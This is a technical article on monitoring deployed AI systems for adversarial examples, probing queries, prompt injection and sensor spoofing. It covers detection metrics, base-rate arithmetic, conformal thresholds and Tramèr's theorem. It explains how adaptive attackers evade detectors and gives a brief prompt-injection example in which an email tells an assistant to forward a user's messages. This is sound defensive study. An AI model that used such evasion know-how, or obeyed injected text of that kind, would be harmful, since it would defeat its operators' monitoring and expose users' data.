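# Detecting adversarial attacks and sensor spoofing against deployed AI systems

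## What a monitor watches and how its errors are counted

People who deploy AI systems rarely control all of the systems' inputs. A car's camera records whatever stands by the road, a chatbot takes in whatever a user or a web page supplies, and a navigation receiver picks up any radio signal on the right frequency. An attacker can use these inputs to make a system fail without touching its code. Attack detection is the attempt to notice such attacks as they happen, usually with a monitor (or detector), which is a program that scores each input, output or sensor reading and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

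Weather and obstruction both lower a classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its own top answer, so a drop in confidence alone cannot identify the cause. Suppose a car's traffic-sign classifier, a model that sorts pictures of signs into known types, labels the sign ahead "stop" with a confidence of 0.98 for several frames, then 0.55 on the next. Fog may have drifted across the road, the lens may be dirty, or somebody may have doctored the sign. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) found that a dirty lens can halve the performance of sign detectors. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour and ran the pictures through five detection models. Fog and low light did the most damage, and objects that partly hid the sign delayed its recognition.

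### The four attacks

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a well-known case in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs and a classifier misread them. A person typically still recognises what the altered picture shows.

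Attackers use probing queries to learn about a model from outside. They submit many inputs and record the answers, either to find an alteration that fools the model or to extract details of the model itself (model extraction). For instance, an attacker might upload several hundred near-identical copies of one photograph to an online labelling service and note how the label changes. Each upload looks like an ordinary request on its own. According to the same NIST taxonomy, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier.

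Prompt injection is the placing of text in a language model's input to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because these models receive instructions and data through the same channel. For example, an attacker might send an email that instructs the recipient's AI assistant to forward the recipient's messages to a stranger. In an indirect attack, the attacker hides the text in a document or web page that the system later retrieves, and the victim is often the system's user.

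Sensor spoofing means feeding a sensor a false signal that it processes as real. A transmitter that imitates navigation satellites can cause an aircraft's receiver to compute a position many kilometres from the true one. Jamming, a cruder attack, drowns the real signal in noise so that the sensor cannot read it, and the loss of signal is usually obvious. With a doctored road sign, the camera records the sign correctly and the error arises in the classifier, so the attack is neither spoofing nor jamming.

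### Where a monitor can look

The earliest place a monitor can watch is the input, before the model runs. The monitor may be a filter for suspicious text or a second network trained to recognise attacked images. In *AEGIS*, Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026) put such a network at the front of their detection system and trained it on clean images and five types of attack. This approach requires training another model and running it on every input. An adversarial example may also fall well within the range of ordinary inputs, which leaves little for an input monitor to detect.

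Monitoring a classifier's confidence takes almost no extra computation, because the classifier already produces it in a single forward pass (one run of the input through the network). However, Boughdiri et al. point out that attackers can produce wrong answers with high confidence, which is a problem for early detectors that relied on attacks lowering it. A monitor can also repeat the classification on slightly changed copies of the input and check whether the answer stays the same. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, used six mild changes, including a small rotation, blur and added noise, and the check took 8 to 15 times as much computation as confidence alone. Another method is to run several different models and measure how much they disagree, which requires enough computation to run them all.

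A monitor can also read the model's internal activity, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, and compare it with the patterns that ordinary inputs of the same class produce. This can expose an attack even when the model's final answer looks normal. Customers who rent a model over the internet usually can't run this check because they lack access to the model's internals. Statistical checks of this kind do well in controlled settings, but Boughdiri and colleagues say they often do worse on deeper networks and more complex data.

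For a language model that can send messages or run programs (an agent), the output or action may be the most important thing to monitor. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, note that checking only the final answer can miss an unsafe action that led to a correct answer, so the monitor has to follow each step and each use of a tool. This requires more logging. The alarm may also come after an email has been sent, unless the system holds every action until the monitor has scored it, which slows the work.

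Probing shows up mainly in the history of queries, because any single request contains almost no evidence of it. To detect it, the operator must store past requests, link them to accounts and compare each new request with many old ones. Storage costs money and raises privacy questions. Linking requests to accounts also lets the operator restrict or ban an account whose pattern of use looks hostile.

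A monitor can check a sensor against others outside the attacked channel. It usually computes the residual, the difference between a sensor's reading and the value predicted from physics or other sensors. If a satellite receiver puts a car 60 metres ahead of where it was a second ago, and the wheel sensors measured 14 metres, the residual is 46 metres and one of them is wrong. The comparison needs extra hardware and a good estimate of each sensor's normal error. It also works less well when conditions degrade several sensors at once. Heavy rain disturbs lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and fog and glare disturb cameras.

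Operators could in principle watch all six places, but the 94 academic and practitioner sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed mostly cover those from prepared input to model output. None covers an entire production system.

### From raw scores to confidence

A classifier first produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. With logits z₁ to z_K for K classes, the probability of class i is

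$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

and the confidence is the largest of these values.

Suppose the car's classifier has three classes: stop, yield and speed limit. On the clear frame their logits are 6, 1.5 and 1. The exponentials are 403.4, 4.5 and 2.7, which add up to 410.6, so the confidence in "stop" is 403.4/410.6 = 0.98. On the odd frame the logits are 2, 1.5 and 0.4. The exponentials are 7.4, 4.5 and 1.5, which add up to 13.4, so the confidence in "stop" is 0.55, with 0.34 for "yield" and 0.11 for "speed limit".

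The three probabilities always add up to 1, so even a photograph of a brick wall would be scored as some mixture of stop, yield and speed limit. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding ten to all three changes nothing. Confidence therefore measures how far the top class is ahead of the other listed classes, and the formula allows a manipulated picture to put the wrong class far ahead.

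### Counting errors

A monitor that raises an alarm when confidence is low needs a threshold, such as 0.75. Vassilev and colleagues used that figure for a related purpose in their stop-sign simulation. They required the average probability across their five models to reach 0.75 while the car was still farther from the sign than its dry-road stopping distance of 25.55 metres. They chose the number for that manoeuvre and do not offer it as a general standard. An indoor warehouse robot might manage with a lower one.

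Any threshold produces two kinds of error: missed attacks and false alarms (false positives), which are raised when there is no attack. The counts below are made-up examples for a monitor that has scored 10,000 frames.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise one, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, here 90 of 288, or about 31%. The base rate is the share of cases that are attacks, which is 1% in this table. Precision falls as attacks become rarer, even if the monitor doesn't change. Overall accuracy is of little use for judging monitors, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would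 be right on 99% of frames, while this one is right on 97.9%.

Raising the confidence threshold from 0.75 to 0.9 catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, with ties counted as half. For example, if three attacks have suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three harmless inputs have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the attack scores higher in eight of the nine possible attack-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

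AUROC values below 0.5 also occur. When Kalita and Singh attacked image classifiers with very small alterations, using low confidence to detect the attack gave an AUROC of 0.37. This means that in roughly 63 of 100 pairs, the attacked image had higher confidence than the clean one. Falling confidence would therefore have been misleading as a car's only warning, at least for this attack. Their check on slightly changed copies reached 0.83 on the same task.

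AUROC summarises a monitor's performance across all thresholds, including ones that produce far more false alarms than any staff could answer. Two monitors with the same AUROC can have very different true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1%. The true-positive rate at a stated low false-positive rate is therefore generally more useful to anyone who must run a monitor.

### Fixed and adaptive attackers

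All these rates depend on which attacks the test includes. A fixed attacker prepares inputs with a known method, without accounting for the detector, while an adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the attack to evade it.

A true-positive rate of 90% against a fixed attacker describes one collection of attacks. It gives the odds of catching the next attack only if that attack resembles the collection. An adaptive attacker searches for inputs that the monitor misses, and may need only one. Even a correctly measured 90% is therefore weak evidence of how well the monitor will detect an adaptive attacker.

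Researchers have repeatedly published defences that they tested only against weak attackers and that stronger attacks then broke. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues cites one team that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that circumvented 13 defences. Kalita and Singh also tested their own detector against an adaptive attacker. The detector still helped, because the attacker could evade it but then fooled the classifier far less often.

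Not every real attacker is adaptive. The same taxonomy describes a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake log-in pages that collect passwords) that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made with simple image edits and no optimisation. Against attackers like these, results from fixed attacks may be a fair guide to how well a detector will perform. But an operator seldom knows in advance which kind of attacker to expect, and a successful detector gives non-adaptive attackers a reason to adapt.

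### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish what is impossible or necessary for any detector under stated assumptions. For example, NIST cites a theoretical result that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as building a classifier that resists them. Such results don't depend on the product or the year, but they apply to a system only as far as it meets their assumptions.

In a laboratory experiment, the researcher knows which inputs are attacks and can count every error exactly. Attacks are often easier there than in the physical world, since the attacker edits the digital image that goes straight into the model. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Detection and Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks and Anomalies* (2019), the computer scientist Anish Athalye explained that in the physical world an unpredictable transformation comes between the object and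 the model, so the attacker loses direct control of the input. Printing shifts colours, the viewing angle distorts shapes and the light changes, and *The Outline of Deception* (2025) gives these as reasons why physical attacks succeed less often.

Physical tests measure how well attacks work against complete products. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested sign attacks from the academic literature on commercial cars. Some succeeded every time against particular functions, but overall success was much lower than expected, probably in part because many commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reported 97% success for a newer attack on production cars, based on ten passes per scenario on a sunny afternoon.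 Physical tests are expensive, so they tend to cover few vehicles and conditions, and neither study establishes how well the attacks would work on other cars or in the rain.

Independent tests of detectors matter because developers choose their own attacks, data and thresholds, which routinely makes published results impossible to compare. A tester who runs the same undisclosed attacks against every detector removes much of this difficulty, but only for the attacks tested.

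Observing systems in use provides real attackers and real base rates, which laboratory tests cannot, but it does not provide a record of which inputs were attacks. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification, a count that excludes any attempts it missed. Operators can estimate precision by investigating their alarms, but they cannot know the true-positive rate unless they stage attacks themselves or learn of missed attacks some other way. Evidence from live use is also scarce. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 78 approaches and tools for monitoring faults and changing data as well as attacks. Of these, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 had an offline or controlled one, and nine had been evaluated in live production.

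## Theory: rare attacks, false alarms and the limits of detection

In the example of 10,000 frames, 1% were attacks and precision was about 31%. Attacks on a busy public service may be far rarer, and precision can then fall so low that nobody has time to look at the alarms.

### Precision when attacks are rare

Precision follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared. Let π be the base rate, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate. Attacks that raise an alarm make up a share π × TPR of all cases, and harmless cases that raise one make up (1 − π) × FPR. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

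$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its monitor has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor raises 95 real alarms and, because it flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless inputs, 9,999 false ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 95/10,094, or 0.94%. If each alarm took five minutes to check, staff would spend about 840 hours a day checking them.

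Catching every attack would barely increase the share of alarms that are real, to 100 in 10,099. Lowering the false-positive rate has a much larger effect, as these figures for the same service show.

| False-positive rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.0095% | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

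Half the alarms are real only when the false-positive rate falls to about 0.0095%, or one harmless input in 10,500.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that monitors computer systems for break-ins. Its example is a small installation with a few tens of workstations, which might write a million log records a day. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, so the base rate was 2 in 100,000 records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would then need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. The true-positive rate mattered much less. With the false-positive rate at 1 in 100,000, lowering the true-positive rate from 100% to 70% reduced the share of real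 alarms from about 66% to 58%.

Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests of detectors. Those that flagged anything unusual mostly had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Some that looked for known attack patterns came close to the requirement, but their detection rates fell sharply on new kinds of attack. These results are a quarter of a century old and concern computer logs and network traffic, so they don't show how good today's monitors are, but the arithmetic still applies to any monitor.

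He assumed that a security officer would tolerate at most half of all alarms being false, and he thought even that generous. Nobody had tested this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. He concluded that most operators would have lost all faith in a device by the time half of its warnings were false.

Inputs that raise no alarm, by contrast, are nearly always harmless. In the example, 989,906 inputs pass without an alarm, and only five of them are attacks. But 99.99% of all inputs are harmless with or without a monitor, so this result is less reassuring than it looks.

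How much precision an operator needs depends on what follows an alarm. With 95 real alarms to 9,999 false ones, acting on every alarm is worthwhile if a missed attack does more than about 105 times as much harm as a needless response. That may well be true if the response is an automatic second check and the attack could empty a bank account, but it is much less likely if the response is to lock out a customer. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies for the same dilemma with break-ins, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

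Published precision figures can mislead when attacks make up a far larger share of the test than of real traffic. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, a detector for vision-language models (language models that also accept images). SAEgis reads the model's internal activity and counts the features that attacked images tend to activate. In one test with 100 clean and 100 attacked images, it caught 99 of the attacks and flagged about two clean images, a precision of 98%. At the same rates, a service with 100 attacks among a million daily inputs would get about 20,000 false alarms a day, and precision would be about 0.5%. Researchers have measured similar drops in precision in detectors of prompt injection.

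The number of false alarms also depends on the unit being scored. Axelsson grouped his million records into 100,000 events of ten records each. This left the base rate unchanged, but at a given false-positive rate it cut daily false alarms tenfold. An operator of an AI service can do something similar by scoring accounts instead of single requests, but must then keep a history of queries.

### Adding a second check

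Bayes' rule makes it easy to combine evidence when written in terms of odds. Before any alarm, the odds are 100 attacks to 999,900 harmless inputs, or 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies these odds by TPR/FPR, which is 95 for this monitor, raising them to 95 to 9,999. If a second, independent check with the same rates also raises an alarm, it multiplies the odds by 95 again, and they become 9,025 to 9,999, slightly worse than even.

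Each day, the second check receives the 10,094 flagged inputs. It keeps the flag on 95% of the 95 attacks, about 90, and on 1% of the 9,999 harmless inputs, about 100. Precision rises from 0.94% to about 47%, but five more attacks are missed. The second check can be slow because it runs on only 1% of the traffic. A check that needed 15 times as much computation as the classifier, like the most demanding version of the check that Kalita and Singh tested, would add only about 15% to the total computation.

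The operator could instead raise an alarm when either check fires. That would catch 99.75% of attacks but produce nearly 20,000 false alarms a day, so it makes sense only where a missed attack would do very serious harm and a false alarm takes very little effort to handle.

Independence here means that harmless inputs that trip the first check are no more likely than other harmless inputs to trip the second, and that the same holds among attacks. Real signals often break this condition. Fog, for instance, can both lower a classifier's confidence and make its answer unstable. Suppose the second check still flags 1% of harmless inputs overall, but 30% of those that the first check has already flagged. About 3,000 false alarms then remain beside the 90 real ones, so precision is about 3%. If the two checks fail on exactly the same inputs, the second adds nothing. An adaptive attacker can also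 design a single input to evade both checks.

A small test of SAEgis shows how hard it is to predict what a second signal will add. The detector can average its feature counts over several layers of the model. In a test on medical images, using a different attack from the one its developers used to choose the features, the first vision layer alone caught 83 of 100 attacked images. Averaging in another vision layer, which caught 56 on its own, lowered the figure to 79. Averaging in a later layer, where image information passes to the language model, raised it to 90, although that layer caught only 30 on its own. The paper suggests that the early layers respond to fine texture and the later one to changes across the whole picture. Differences of a few images in 100 are limited evidence, but a weak signal that errs on different inputs may add more than a stronger one that makes the same mistakes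 as the first.

### Setting a threshold from harmless data

Operators usually have plenty of ordinary inputs but few examples of the attacks they will face. They can still choose a threshold with the quantile rule. They score a set of harmless inputs (the calibration set), choose a tolerable false-positive rate α, and set the threshold at the score that only a share α of the set exceeds. SAEgis used α = 2% and 100 clean images, so its threshold depended on the two or three highest scores.

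This procedure ensures that at most 2% of the calibration images raise an alarm. They write that the same limit holds for clean samples, but new clean images may exceed the threshold more often, because a hundred images give only a rough estimate of where the top 2% of scores begins.

Conformal methods, a family of statistical techniques based on ranking, put the rule on firmer ground. Let s₁ to sₙ be the suspicion scores of n harmless calibration inputs and s the score of a new input. The conformal p-value of the new input is

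$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores} \ge s}{n+1}$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when p is at most α. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) states the guarantee: for a harmless input that is exchangeable with the calibration set, the probability of an alarm is at most α. Exchangeable means that shuffling the order of the inputs would not change their joint probability. The reason is simple. If the new input comes from the same source as the other n, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. With 100 calibration images and α = 2%, an alarm requires one of the top two places, and the chance of that is 2/101, or 1.98%. The argument works for any scoring method and any shape of distribution.

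The guarantee does not limit how many attacks the monitor misses. A monitor that assigned scores at random would satisfy it and catch about 2% of attacks. Low false-positive rates also require a lot of data, because p-values move in steps of 1/(n + 1). To reach the earlier example's 0.0095%, the operator needs more than 10,500 harmless inputs. With only that many, the highest score among them would set the threshold.

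The probability in the guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, not a probability for the one they have. With 100 images and a target of 2%, about 9% of calibration sets would produce a monitor whose real false-positive rate is above 4%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) gives a stricter guarantee that holds, with high probability, for the operator's own calibration set, though monitors that use it sometimes detect fewer outliers. Its results also give an upper bound on the false-positive rate of any detector at every threshold.

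An operator can also use conformal p-values to control precision by limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of m inputs from smallest to largest. It finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the highest false discovery rate the operator will accept, and raises an alarm on the first k inputs. For a million inputs, q = 50% and 190 alarms, the cutoff is 190 × 0.5/1,000,000, or 0.0095%, which matches the figure from Bayes' rule.

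However, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the p-values in a batch depend on one another, because they all come from the same calibration set. A set that is unrepresentative by chance shifts all of them. The false discovery rate is also only the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, so the actual share on a given day may be higher. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the actual share in a batch.

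All these guarantees assume that new harmless inputs follow the same distribution as the calibration set, so they no longer hold if the inputs drift. In one SAEgis experiment, for example, the developers set up the detector on medical images and tested it on ordinary photographs. The precision and detection rates they report imply that the version that averages three layers flagged 22 of 100 clean photographs, against a target of two. A simpler detector, which compared the model's internal activity with average patterns for clean and attacked images, flagged all 100 clean images in a similar test.

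Drift can also push scores down, so the monitor misses attacks without raising more alarms. A single-layer version of SAEgis caught 79 of 100 attacked medical images when its developers set it up on medical images, but only 66 when they set it up on everyday pictures. In the second case it raised about one false alarm, so an operator who watched only the number of alarms would not have noticed the problem.

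Recalibrating on recent inputs restores the guarantee only if those inputs are harmless. Axelsson noted that an attacker may train a self-learning detector to classify hostile activity as normal. Undetected attacks in a calibration set have a similar effect, since their high scores raise the threshold.

### Tramèr's theorem

A guarantee about missed attacks is much harder to obtain. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector with such a guarantee could in principle be turned into a classifier that resists attack, which researchers have struggled for years to build.

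The theorem uses a distance d between inputs, for example the largest change to any pixel. A detector, in this setting, is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε on an image x with true label y if it meets two conditions:

- It labels x itself as y.
- For every altered image within distance ε of x, it either answers y or rejects the image.

The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. A classifier without the option to reject is robust at distance ε/2 if it answers y for every image within ε/2 of x. Tramèr showed that one can convert a detector robust at ε on some share of images into a classifier that is robust at ε/2 on at least the same share and at least as accurate on clean images.

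The constructed classifier works as follows on an image z, which an attacker may have altered:

1. Run the detector on z. If the detector gives a label, output it.
2. If the detector rejects z, search all images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector does not reject, and output the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

Suppose ε is 8 steps of pixel brightness and an attacker has changed a picture of a stop sign by at most 4 steps. The detector is robust within 8 steps of the original, so it either labels the altered picture "stop" or rejects it. If it rejects the picture, the search covers every picture within 4 steps of the altered one. By the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), all of those pictures are within 4 + 4 = 8 steps of the original, so any label the search finds must be "stop". The search always finds a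 label, because the original is within its range and the detector accepts the original.

Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped digits but correct only one, by choosing the nearer message. In both cases, detection can handle changes roughly twice as large as correction can.

The classifier is impractical because it has to check every image within a given distance, and no efficient way to do that is known for a neural network. The construction proves that a robust classifier exists and describes it exactly, but the classifier would be too slow to use. It needs no training data beyond what the detector used, which matters because Tramèr cites evidence that the shortage of robust classifiers has more to do with data than with computing power. If that is right, a slow robust classifier would be almost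 as surprising as a fast one.

Conversely, one can build a detector that is robust at ε from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector runs the classifier on z and searches within ε/2 of z for an image with a different label. If it finds one, it rejects z, and otherwise it outputs the classifier's answer. To see why, suppose the attacker has moved an image by ε and the detector accepts the altered image with a wrong label. Every image within ε/2 of the altered image must then have that wrong label, including the one halfway back to the original. But the halfway image is also within ε/2 of the original, where the robust classifier gives the right label, which is a contradiction. This detector loses some accuracy because it also rejects clean images close to the boundary between two classes.

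### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check whether the claims made for 14 published detectors were plausible. Where a paper reported error rates instead of robustness, he added up the false-positive rate, the rate of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate, then subtracted the sum from 100% to get the minimum robust accuracy the paper was claiming. He then compared each claim with the robust accuracy of the best classifiers of the time at half the distance.

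One detector for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another detector had an error rate of 5% on unaltered images, missed up to 19% of attacks and had a false-positive rate of up to 20%. Subtracting these from 100% gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%, but the best classifier at half that detector's distance reached 10%. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any known one.

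Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art. That fits most of the 12, but the margins vary considerably. One detector implied 43% where the best classifier had 36%, and another implied 7% against 5%. But adding up the error rates can count the same failure twice, so the claims made for the detectors may have been stronger than these figures suggest.

Such a result could mean that the detector's developers made an unnoticed breakthrough in classification or that they overstated what their detector could do. Tramèr thinks overstatement is more likely, and stronger attacks did later break a number of the detectors. Most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr read their results as approximate claims about every attack within the distance. The comparison would not refute a developer who claimed only to catch the attacks they tested.

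The theorem fits published results better when researchers can prove robustness instead of estimating it from attacks. Tramèr compared a classifier that was provably robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images, for changes of up to 4 of 255 brightness steps, with a detector that was provably robust on 37% for changes of up to 8 steps. When the limits were doubled to 8 steps for the classifier and 16 for the detector, the figures were 33% and 32%.

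### Attacks outside the theorem

Both proofs need a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr notes that the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't obey it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign unless someone finds a suitable distance. It also assumes that the attacker can place the whole input anywhere within ε, so it doesn't cover checks against a second sensor that the attacker can't reach or against a record of earlier queries.

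Robustness in the theorem is also measured against the worst alteration within the distance, even if no attacker could find it. A detector may fail because of a few altered images that would take millions of queries to find. Tramèr's result does not show how such a detector would perform against an attacker who has limited queries or doesn't know how it works.

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, dropped the limit on distance and extended the theory to models that generate text or images. They compared detection with mitigation, in which the defender must either answer a manipulated input correctly or flag it. They proved that the two are equivalent for classifiers and that converting one into the other doesn't require a slow search. To turn mitigation into detection, the defender compares the mitigated answer with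 the original model's and raises an alarm if they differ. This result is easier to reach than Tramèr's because the defender may flag an input instead of answering, while Tramèr's classifier must always answer.

The comparison fails when an input has many good answers. Two sound models asked for a poem will almost certainly write different ones, so the defender would flag nearly every request. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task for which mitigation is possible and detection is provably impossible, given several cryptographic assumptions. They built the task from encrypted data and digital signatures, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on ordinary chatbots.

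### The model as part of a larger system

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) reject judging a defence's worth by its worst case, arguing that researchers demand near-perfect defences while allowing attackers almost any advantage. They examine an attack from Xu and colleagues (2023), in which a hospital employee hides an improper look-up of a patient's record from a monitor. The attack assumes that the employee has full access to the monitor's model. Even in the version where the employee knows only part of the access logs, that part is about 30% of a week's log, or nearly 25,000 entries, whereas a doctor who worked seven days would see about 140 patients. Eykholt and colleagues argue that anyone with that much access would probably come from the technical staff and could bypass the monitor altogether.

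A deployed model is one component among many. An attacker has to learn about the system, gain access and usually try things out before the attack succeeds, and the operator can interfere at each stage with logs, request limits and account bans. A detector can therefore be useful without stopping every adversarial example, if it slows the attacker down and gives staff time to respond. In one trial, an attack that saw only the model's outputs needed about 63 to 72 queries on average to fool an image classifier, and the probing was easy to notice because successive queries were very similar.

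This reply addresses a different question from Tramèr's theorem, and the two are compatible. It also has limits, some of which Eykholt and colleagues concede. Defenders still need a robust model against an attacker who already has a finished adversarial example. Monitoring queries does little against an attacker who prepares the attack on a separate copy of the model. An imperfect detector gives defenders time only if someone can tell its real alarms from false ones.

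Suppose the monitor with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% checks the million daily inputs, which come from 100,000 users who send ten each. Suppose also that its errors are independent from one input to the next. If the operator locks an account at its first alarm, an attacker has a 5% chance of getting an attack through before losing the account, but about 9,600 honest users a day are also locked out. If the operator waits for a second alarm on the same day, only about 430 honest users are locked out, and the attacker's chance per account rises to just under 10%. In practice, more than 430 would probably be locked out, because false alarms tend to cluster. A user with a scratched camera lens, for example, may trigger one with every picture.

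## Laboratory experiments on image and tabular classifiers

The account-locking monitor in the last example had error rates chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The researchers below measured how well particular detectors work, mostly on small digital photographs.

### Confidence under attack

Early detectors had some reason to rely on low confidence as a sign of attack. In 2017 Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that a classifier's confidence separates its correct answers from its ordinary mistakes much better than chance. It seemed reasonable that confidence would also help detect attacks, because a classifier should be unsure about a picture that an attacker has pushed just across the boundary between two classes.

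But many attacks go well past the boundary. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard laboratory attack, changes an image in small steps that each increase the classifier's error, while keeping the total change to each pixel within a fixed budget. A budget of 2/255 allows each pixel value to change by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Steps taken after the label has changed raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer.

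Kalita and Singh ran PGD against 14 publicly released classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They tested each classifier three times, with 500 pictures each time, and measured how well several scores separated clean pictures from attacked ones. The table gives the average AUROC. The last two scores use the classifier's internal activity.

| Score | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
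|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Low consistency | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Distance from normal internal features | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Movement of internal features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

At the largest budget, the attacked picture had the higher confidence in about 98 of 100 pairs. A monitor that flagged high confidence would have done very well on this test but would be useless in practice, because classifiers are usually very confident about ordinary pictures too (one of these networks averaged 0.96), and other attacks leave confidence low.

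### Consistency under small changes

To compute the consistency score, the monitor makes six copies of the picture. It rotates one by two degrees, brightens one by 10%, raises the contrast of one by 10%, adds faint noise to one, blurs one slightly and compresses one as a JPEG. It then classifies the original and the copies.

Label stability, S, is the share of copies that keep the original answer. Confidence deviation, D, is the average size of the change in confidence. The consistency score combines them:

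$$C = \alpha S + (1-\alpha)(1-D)$$

Kalita and Singh set α to 0.5, which gives the two parts equal weight. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "stop" with a confidence of 0.98. Five of its six copies keep the label, with confidences of 0.96, 0.95, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.93, but the classifier labels the blurred copy "yield" with a confidence of 0.60. Then S is 5/6, or 0.83, and D is 0.57/6, or 0.095. The consistency score is 0.5 × 0.83 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.095), or 0.87. This would be rather low, since the 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers had average scores between 0.956 and 0.977 on clean pictures.

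Consistency beat confidence in all 42 attack runs at every budget. Kalita and Singh had predicted this before running the experiment, so they are less likely to have picked out a lucky result. The attack in these runs did not take the detector into account.

They reported AUROC for these runs but no false-positive rate at a chosen threshold. Their measurements on clean pictures suggest that false alarms could be a serious problem. In another group of networks, JPEG compression alone changed the answer for 21.7% of clean pictures in CIFAR-10 and 5.1% in STL-10, a collection of larger photographs. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever any copy changed the answer would have false-positive rates at least as high as those rates.

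### Ordinary mistakes

Kalita and Singh studied attacks, but they mainly tested whether consistency can find a classifier's ordinary mistakes on clean pictures. Confidence was better at this. They ran 201 evaluations on CIFAR-10, STL-10, and collections of landscape and street scenes and of retinal scans. The models included older image networks, newer transformers and small ensembles (groups of models whose answers are combined).

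On average, confidence detected mistakes better than consistency in every group of models. For image networks with only a newly trained final layer, confidence had an AUROC of 0.876 and consistency 0.819. The gap was smaller for networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, at 0.920 against 0.904. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.90, label stability did no better than chance. Consistency also needs seven passes through the network, while confidence needs one.

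The reason lies in the margin, the gap between the two highest logits. For a small change to the picture to alter the answer, the fall in the top logit plus the rise in a rival must at least equal the margin. If Δ is the list of changes in all the logits and ‖Δ‖ is its Euclidean length, an altered answer requires

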